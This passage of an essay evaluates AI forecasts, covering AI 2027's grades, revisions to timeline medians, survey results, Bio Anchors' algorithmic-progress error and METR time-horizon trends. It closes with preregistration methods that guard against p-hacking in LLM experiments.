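| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. The best score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Taking all the numerical predictions together, the group estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the story predicted.

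That figure depends on how much weight each prediction gets. The simple average of the 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew roughly as fast as predicted. The group preferred to combine the predictions within each topic first and then average across topics, which gave 58% to 66%. For example, if seven computing predictions ran at full pace and eight others, two on each of four topics, ran at half pace, the average over predictions would be 73% and the average over topics would be 60%.

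In the story, the final sprint begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If the world continues at 84% of the story's pace, it will reach that point after 25 months, in May 2027. At 58%, it will take 36 months, until April 2028. The group chose its weights on the grounds that computing power matters less than what AI can do with it. That choice lowered the group's own grade, so it doesn't look self-serving. Still, nobody would have to judge the group's motives if it had published the weights with the story.

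A different problem arose because Kokotajlo's group shared a graph that misrepresented its own forecasting model. The graph showed growth in AI models' *time horizons*, a measure used by METR, the group that ran the trial with programmers. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, time horizons were growing at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace that the forecasting model actually implied for a world like the story's. The shortfall against the graph is therefore not evidence against the forecasting model. Readers who relied on the graph still got a poor forecast, and a less candid forecaster could have reported whichever figure looked better.

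### A story is not a median forecast

A pace below 1 doesn't contradict what the group believed, because the story described the course of events its writers thought most likely rather than their median forecast. For example, someone might give artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030.

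The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the writers' own median forecasts for AGI, by which they meant AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. At a steady pace, reaching AGI in mid-2031 would mean progress at less than half the speed in the story. By that standard, progress at 65% of the story's speed was faster than Lifland expected.

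Individual details were even less likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the story's account of the AIs' goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. An error in such a detail is therefore weak evidence against the writers' views.

At least one outside grader was more generous than the group itself. *Checking in on AI-2027* called *AI 2027*'s predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind. But the two grades are closer than they sound, because these predictions looked only a few months ahead. If something predicted in April for August happens in September, it has taken five months instead of four, which is a pace of 80%.

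### Forecasts that moved later, then sooner

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their own forecasts several times since the story came out. The table gives their median forecasts for AGI and for an *automated coder*, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
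| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland did so partly because the group had corrected its model and partly because of evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. Newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecasts with a median date in the new ones.

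The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates then moved closer. Kokotajlo estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been a sensible reaction, but the required length is a free parameter, so the model's new date partly reflected his changed impression.

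In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when the automated coder would arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They found it encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates, but they had chosen the parameters of all three themselves. In a note, they acknowledged that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from a simple version of one method before setting his values for it.

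They also regraded *AI 2027* at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and used 75% to work out new dates. This doesn't show that progress had sped up since February, because they had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 test scores, where SWE-bench had been a bad miss. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but it means that the 65% and the 75% are grades for different sets of predictions.

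The group's worst miss was its forecast that public attention to AI would grow, since the poll it had chosen showed no increase. The group suspected that it had picked the wrong measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. One commenter trusted the poll more, because the group mostly hears from people who care about AI, and the group agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the poll too. The group also considered leaving the measure out because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is a good reason, but it would have been more convincing if the group had given it before the prediction failed.

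### Five months ahead of the story

The group changed its forecasts again in November because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself had sped up progress about 1.7 times, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

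Kokotajlo and the others in his group now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

If the measurement is right, a result that had less than a 4% probability under a model is a serious failure for that model. But METR's figure is an estimate with a wide range, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important data behind it to protect trade secrets. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the surprise is due to the model and how much to the measurement.

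Lifland and colleagues trusted METR's estimate, and for one new forecast they kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched it, which gave a median of February 2027. This is accommodation, and they had not settled why the model went wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the new forecast doesn't depend on the model alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but thought many of them should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, given what AI companies were already saying.

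### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 replied. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best AI results at the end of 2025.

| Test | What it involves | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
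|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks because forecasters' errors largely cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were typically about 30% too low, and people who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. On Cybench, some forecasters erred because they assumed companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

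Forecasters did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included out-of-date numbers for OpenAI, when the true figure was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew to about 4.8 times that figure.

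The forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it to "high".

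Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with 58% for revenue. The revenue figure isn't enough to show that the forecasters were overconfident in general, because a single outcome tested all the revenue ranges. One surprising year for AI companies could make most of the ranges look too narrow.

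Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the five tests than those who expected it by 2030, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good. The results are therefore little evidence for either view of when such AI will arrive.

People can agree about test scores and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland differ largely over how much progress on tests reveals about progress towards AGI. If both expect the same score, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so even an accurate forecast doesn't favor either view. The survey could have separated them better by asking about work outside tests, such as how much companies would cut their hiring of programmers.

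### Ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey, although she too had expected revenue of only about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate was 24 hours at the end of the year, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

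By early March, Cotra thought her earlier forecast looked much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains that METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for the previous model. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure such long time horizons, so her new forecast could be correct without anyone being able to show it.

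She had also named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her interim verdicts, which she reached with help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
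| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a longer film fit for a festival | No |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | No |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably |

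Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, a year after Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano over a gold medal. Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the first five tasks and one of the second five by December. By mid-August it had managed about three of the first five and perhaps one of the second. If it had managed no more by the end of the year, her forecasts would have been nearly perfect. She based her impression of speed on how early in the year the successes came, but she had not predicted dates within the year.

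Cotra's prediction about a maths paper shows how easily a careful forecaster can choose the wrong words. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with arguments that computers could check. Cotra was ready to count the prediction as met, but several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking of the mathematics when she specified a paper. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

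### Nearly half right, but compared with what?

The State of AI Report (2026) has the longest of these records. Since 2018, this annual review has ended with predictions for the next twelve months. Its writers have graded 69 of them, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

Because the predictions came without probabilities, nobody can tell whether 48% is good. The writers argue that most of the events were unlikely, such as a particular acquisition falling through. If well-informed outsiders had given each event a 20% chance, they would have expected about 14 hits, and 33 would be remarkable. At 50% each, they would have expected 34 or 35, slightly more than the writers got. Collecting outsiders' forecasts at the time would have settled the matter with little effort.

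The writers admit that partial hits leave room for generous grading. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, they counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The success rate for that year is therefore 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The writers publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can regrade the predictions themselves.

Many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The writers might deserve some credit for understanding the conflict, but the timing error might still have mattered to a company that rearranged its supplies in 2018 because of the prediction.

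### Easy predictions and missing tests

When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. Some of these were very safe predictions. For example, the story describes a company that trains its AI to follow a written document of goals and rules, and the group noted that real companies were already doing this when the story came out. In another passage, companies update their models "frequently". The group counted this as correct because companies were releasing models more often, but one reader had taken it to mean retraining every day or week and gave the prediction a B.

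Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, but it wasn't clear how likely Anthropic thought this was. Its wording, "we expect", suggests more than 50% but isn't a number. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research tries to make the forecast precise enough to be proven wrong. It also warns that it could take time to learn whether the forecast was right if companies keep their most powerful models to themselves.

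Even a precise forecast can become meaningless if the test changes. The makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that people were forecasting. OpenAI stopped rating the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions, so the AI Digest had to cancel its question about that rating.

Forecasters also can't predict scores on tests that nobody has invented. By February 2026, the AI Futures Project considered several newer tests among the most important signs of progress, but *AI 2027* contained no forecasts for them because they didn't exist when the group wrote it. Forecasters looking several years ahead can instead predict quantities that will still exist, such as revenue, or describe a task and say who will judge whether AI has done it. Cotra did something like this with the birthday party, but by August nobody had documented an AI organising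 one from start to finish, and the two AI models helping her gave different answers about whether it had happened.

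## Should AI be forecast from explicit models or from observed trends?

One way to forecast AI is to build a model of what progress depends on and calculate when AI will reach some level. Another is to find a measured quantity that has grown steadily and extend its trend. The best-known model put human-level AI decades later than most AI forecasters now expect. Its biggest mistake was in a trend it had extended, so its error doesn't clearly favour extending trends over building models.

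### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who set ten tasks for 2026, released the model in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, and when someone would first be able to afford it.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how Cotra estimated the computation human-level AI would need, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors. For example, such an AI might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. At the high end, training it might take as much computation as all animals performed during the evolution of humanity. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

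She then estimated how fast that gap would close. Companies spend more each year, each dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth in *effective compute*. If the gap is a factor of G and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

log G / log g.

Suppose, to pick a round number, that human-level AI needs 10¹¹ times as much effective compute as GPT-3 had.

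| Yearly growth in computation | Wait if algorithms improve 30% a year | Wait if they improve 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 16 years | 11 years |
| 1.4-fold | 42 years | 18 years |

Cotra's calculation was more elaborate, and its median fell in the 2050s.

### Where the calculation went wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year, because each year companies used 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had come close on spending and chip prices, years before the current boom in data centres, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her worst error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the later estimate was 200%.

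The report shows where the 30% came from. Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that by 2019 it took about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, so algorithms had improved by about 68% a year. She then chose a slower rate, partly because she thought researchers would progress faster on a narrow benchmark than on a kind of system nobody had yet built. Later research suggested that even 68% was too low, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find, and progress on harder tasks was much faster.

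Over ten years, algorithms that improve by 30% a year become 14 times as efficient. At 68% a year they become about 180 times as efficient, and at 200% about 59,000 times. Cotra's figure would have been far too low even without her adjustment.

She had also written that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress," which told readers where to look for mistakes. If she had published only a hunch that human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s, critics could have said the date was too late but could not have traced the mistake to one study of image recognition.

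Researchers measured algorithmic progress directly and did not work backwards from a preferred date. This reduces the risk that the diagnosis is itself accommodation, since it is easy to find a number that would have given a better date once the date looks wrong. The same measurements could have exposed the error years before anyone built a human-level AI. As the table shows, the resulting delay depends on the rest of the model. The algorithm error adds only about six years to the wait if computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, but decades if that growth slows.

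### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a fictional dialogue. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* restates his argument that someone who doesn't understand how intelligence works cannot get good numbers about it, and that averaging several bad estimates doesn't help.

The essay contrasts Bio Anchors with ordinary rough estimates. To estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States, someone might multiply and divide five quantities, such as how often people buy a car. If each guess is off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the answer will typically be off by a factor of less than five. This method works only because people know roughly how cars are sold. If one of the quantities has nothing to do with the answer, careful work on the others is wasted.

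The essay's main example is the evolution anchor. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, worms whose nervous systems have little bearing on how humans evolved. Astral Codex Ten defends the model by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the date. The essay compares this to an economist's forecast that includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. The middle of the forecast might look sensible, but a prime minister would have good reason to doubt the economist.

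A commenter on the essay suggests that institutions get the conclusions they find comfortable, and retells the story of a retired engineer who fixes a machine with one chalk mark, then bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter thinks anyone can commission a report full of graphs, but the knowledge needed to reach the right answer is mostly tacit.

Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were too late, but it is less clear whether he was right about why. He mainly objected to the comparison with brains, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors fit the progress since 2020 quite well. But he had also warned that new methods could change how much computation AI needs, and faster algorithmic progress is such a change. He declined to put probabilities on particular years, so nobody can calculate how much credit he should gain over Cotra. Outsiders can also recognise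 tacit knowledge only by its track record, as with the person who calls coin tosses correctly.

In *Blind Empiricism*, he complains that people refuse to build models. That complaint is consistent with his objection here if he wants models built from causes that people understand, like the physics behind the moon rocket. A forecaster still has to decide whether anyone understands the causes of AI progress well enough. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises this problem about specific assumptions. Lin doubts that evolution gives an upper limit on the computation required, because nobody knows how to specify a set of AI designs that is small enough to search and contains one capable of human-level intelligence.

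### Extending a measured trend

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calls Bio Anchors "far more theory-laden" than a climate projection and favours measuring what AI can do, citing the growth of METR's time horizons as an example.

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives an AI many tasks that people have timed, then fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the task length at which the AI has a probability p of succeeding is

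h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time and β is how steeply success falls with length. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, its 80% time horizon is only 45 minutes.

A forecaster who extends the trend has to choose a growth rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days. The table starts from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach one working year (2,000 hours) at each rate.

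| Doubling time | Working-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Spring 2030 |
| 185 days | Late 2029 |
| 135 days | Late 2028 |
| 110 days | Spring 2028 |

Errors in the horizon itself matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 135 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

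Extrapolating the trend still depends on a theory. A forecaster has to say what a time horizon of one working year would mean, just as Cotra had to say how much computation would be enough for transformative AI. The time horizon has little bearing on when AI could replace researchers unless the timed tasks resemble research.

### What would break the trend

A comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator will not eventually exceed the speed of light, although extrapolating the car's speed from the first few seconds implies that they will. To know how far a trend will continue, a forecaster needs to know what causes it.

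*METR Time Horizons* attributes the growth to companies greatly increasing *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A company that uses 1% of its computation for this training can increase the training a hundredfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches half, the company can only double it. The essay therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, so its explanation can be tested against what happens in those years.

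Without such a reason, people are bad at predicting when a trend will end. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates in several countries to level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made a similar mistake about solar power. In 2025, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised people who extended METR's line. The sceptic who wrote it added a note in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!"

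A trend can also continue beyond what the test can measure, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warned. In November METR published results from much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

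A measure can stay flat while the abilities it is meant to track improve. OpenAI has published how well each of its models predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models still became far more capable, mainly because of later training and step-by-step reasoning, so anyone who forecast their abilities by extending the pretraining score would have wrongly predicted stagnation.

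### Models that can fit almost any date

Forecasters can combine a measured trend with a theory about how its growth will change, as the AI Futures Project did for *AI 2027*. In one version of its model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at a minute or a month. In 2025 a critic objected that this assumption had little evidence and largely determined the answer. The critic also drew curves for six different stories about AI progress, all of which roughly fitted METR's data so far but implied very different futures.

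Recent data can't easily show which curve is right. After a year, the horizon would have grown 6.3-fold if every doubling took 4.5 months, and 7.7-fold if the first took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was far too wide to distinguish the two. Overfitting is a problem here too, because a forecaster with several such parameters to adjust can fit the past and still produce almost any date.

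Defenders replied that the model was meant as a way to state its authors' beliefs precisely. That is useful, but the date it gives then follows from those beliefs and is not further evidence for them. Readers who doubted that AI progress would soon accelerate had no reason to change their minds.

Bio Anchors also had many adjustable parameters, and its forecast date could move by decades depending on the anchor. But people could measure spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress separately. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time is harder to check, because the evidence for it comes from the same curve it is meant to extend. The best test is to fix the parameters and then compare the forecast with what happens. The AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model in December 2025, but the project's grades for *AI 2027* at least compare dated claims with new evidence.

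### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argued that data from real workplaces contradict these charts. OpenAI and Google had published how often AI agents succeed at tasks their researchers delegate. After allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and *AI 2027*'s were more than 100 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the charts implied.

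Naam praised the forecasters' honesty and said many of their predictions had been "stunningly accurate". He wrote that they had built models because they had no real-world data, and that it was time to stop being "AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists" now that the data exist.

Naam acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are times for generally skilled programmers. A specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of 10, the remaining gap with OpenAI's figure is a factor of 3.3, or a delay of about seven months at one doubling every four months.

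Slower growth would be more serious, because the gap would keep widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks of two lengths. The last two rows of the table come from applying METR's formula to those rates, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
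| Calculated 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so Naam and the people he criticises can each point to a real pattern. The calculation is rough because it uses only two figures for each month, and the 80% horizons fall well outside the range of task lengths those figures cover.

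Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may also come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to hand over what agents do well, and understate it if researchers grew confident and handed over harder work.

### Do workplace data replace theory?

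Naam's data are better understood as a test of a theory than as a substitute for one. The theory is that success on benchmarks carries over to real work. Lee (2026) had questioned it in April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves other people and changing goals. Witkin went further in *Against the METR graph*, saying that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. OpenAI's figures count against the simple theory, since the workplace horizons are much shorter than the benchmark ones. The figures also fit poorly with Witkin's claim, because success rates in real work rose quickly, as benchmark scores did.

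Data about October don't show what will happen next June. Someone who expects the gap to keep widening is either extending a short trend or relying on a theory of why real work is harder. Naam had already made a sceptic's case about self-improving AI two months earlier, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) compares the launch of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back from a beach before a tsunami while most people carry on as normal. People on the beach need a theory of tsunamis to know that the retreating water means they should run.

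The same evidence can also support rival theories. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If AI is responsible, progress could keep accelerating as the models improve, whereas progress driven by spending should slow when spending slows.

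Recent history gives some support to extending trends. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public all expected slower progress over 18 months than occurred. His own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 were also too low. But many of those forecasts were about test scores, which Naam argues overstate what AI can do at work.

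The two sides could settle part of this by forecasting OpenAI's next figures. The 80% horizon will be about 21 minutes in June 2027 if it keeps growing as calculated above, and just over an hour if it doubles every four months. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to adjust for unclear tasks, and OpenAI would have to give its agents a fixed set of tasks, so that neither side could blame the result on what researchers chose to delegate.

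## Can theories about AI behaviour be tested this way?

A theory about AI behaviour predicts what a model will do in some situation and explains why, whereas forecasts of AI progress are mostly about how much AI will be able to do. Researchers can often test such a theory within minutes on an existing model, but a researcher who dislikes the result can reword the prompt and try again just as quickly. Nobody can yet run the decisive experiment for theories about systems more capable than today's.

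### When an experiment costs a dollar

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying such things as the model, its standing instructions and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present the finding as robust.

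Researchers testing a theory about AI behaviour can p-hack by trying different prompts until one gives the result they predicted. Psychologists have to recruit and pay people for each new version of an experiment, which limits how many they try. Trying another prompt takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can leave the other prompts out of the published paper.

In 2023, by contrast, the economist John Horton and colleagues thought preregistration made sense for expensive experiments but saw little benefit in it when one costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it removes the main obstacle to trying versions of an experiment until one works. Others say that publishing the code is enough because anyone can rerun it, but a rerun only repeats the version the researcher selected.

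The objection is still partly right, because a sceptical reader can try other prompts just as easily, as Vaccaro more or less did with anchoring. But readers rarely have the time, and the original researcher already knows which versions failed. Researchers using Vaccaro's template for preregistering these experiments therefore state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, along with the exact model, settings and wording. Researchers can also register a set of prompts and models and promise to report every result.

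The precedent Vaccaro cites is less reassuring. Meta-analysts can also redo their work with almost no effort, and Vaccaro points out that registries for meta-analyses now have wide support. But all 100 preregistered meta-analyses that Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues examined departed from their plans.

### Registering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet

A dated plan for an experiment on an existing model doesn't prove that the prediction came first, because the researcher may have already run the experiment, like the scientist in Douglas and Magnus's example who "predicts" data she collected in secret. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this. The researcher develops the study on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible.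 Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts.

They tried this on two tasks where they knew there was no real effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews were AI-written, though all the reviews were from 2020, before language models were widely available. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and said on which day the person ate fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted a "hack" whenever a combination produced a false effect above a set threshold. They then checked whether the same combination also produced a false effect on the next model.

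| Task | True rate | Counted as a hack | Hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-written reviews | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Choosing the second day as lower in calories | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The team then followed its own protocol and registered the study publicly on the site AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had produced hacks on the previous model failed on Grok. A researcher who registered at a random time during the period studied would have waited about two weeks on average for the next model.

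The calorie result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model judged only 100 pairs of days, and a fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of usable combinations reached the threshold. After one did, the next model reached it 27% of the time, so most of these hacks may have been luck. A lucky result would probably also disappear if the researcher tested the same model on new diaries.

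The review task provides more convincing evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged reviews in batches of ten, it called 11% to 13% of them AI-written, depending on the settings. The next models to give usable answers under the same settings called none of them AI-written. Hacks carried over 26% of the time in this task, compared with 12% across all combinations that reached the threshold, so some prompts mislead more than one model.

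To check whether the safeguard also hid real effects, the team created some by resampling the diaries so that the second day was lower more often. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second run of the same model did.

Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for studies that use AI as a measuring instrument. For a theory about AI behaviour, a failed prediction about the next model is harder to interpret, because the new model may really behave differently. The theorist therefore needs to say beforehand which models the theory covers. The protocol also offers less protection against people who can use a model before its release, such as its developer's employees.

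### Twenty-two passes and twelve failures

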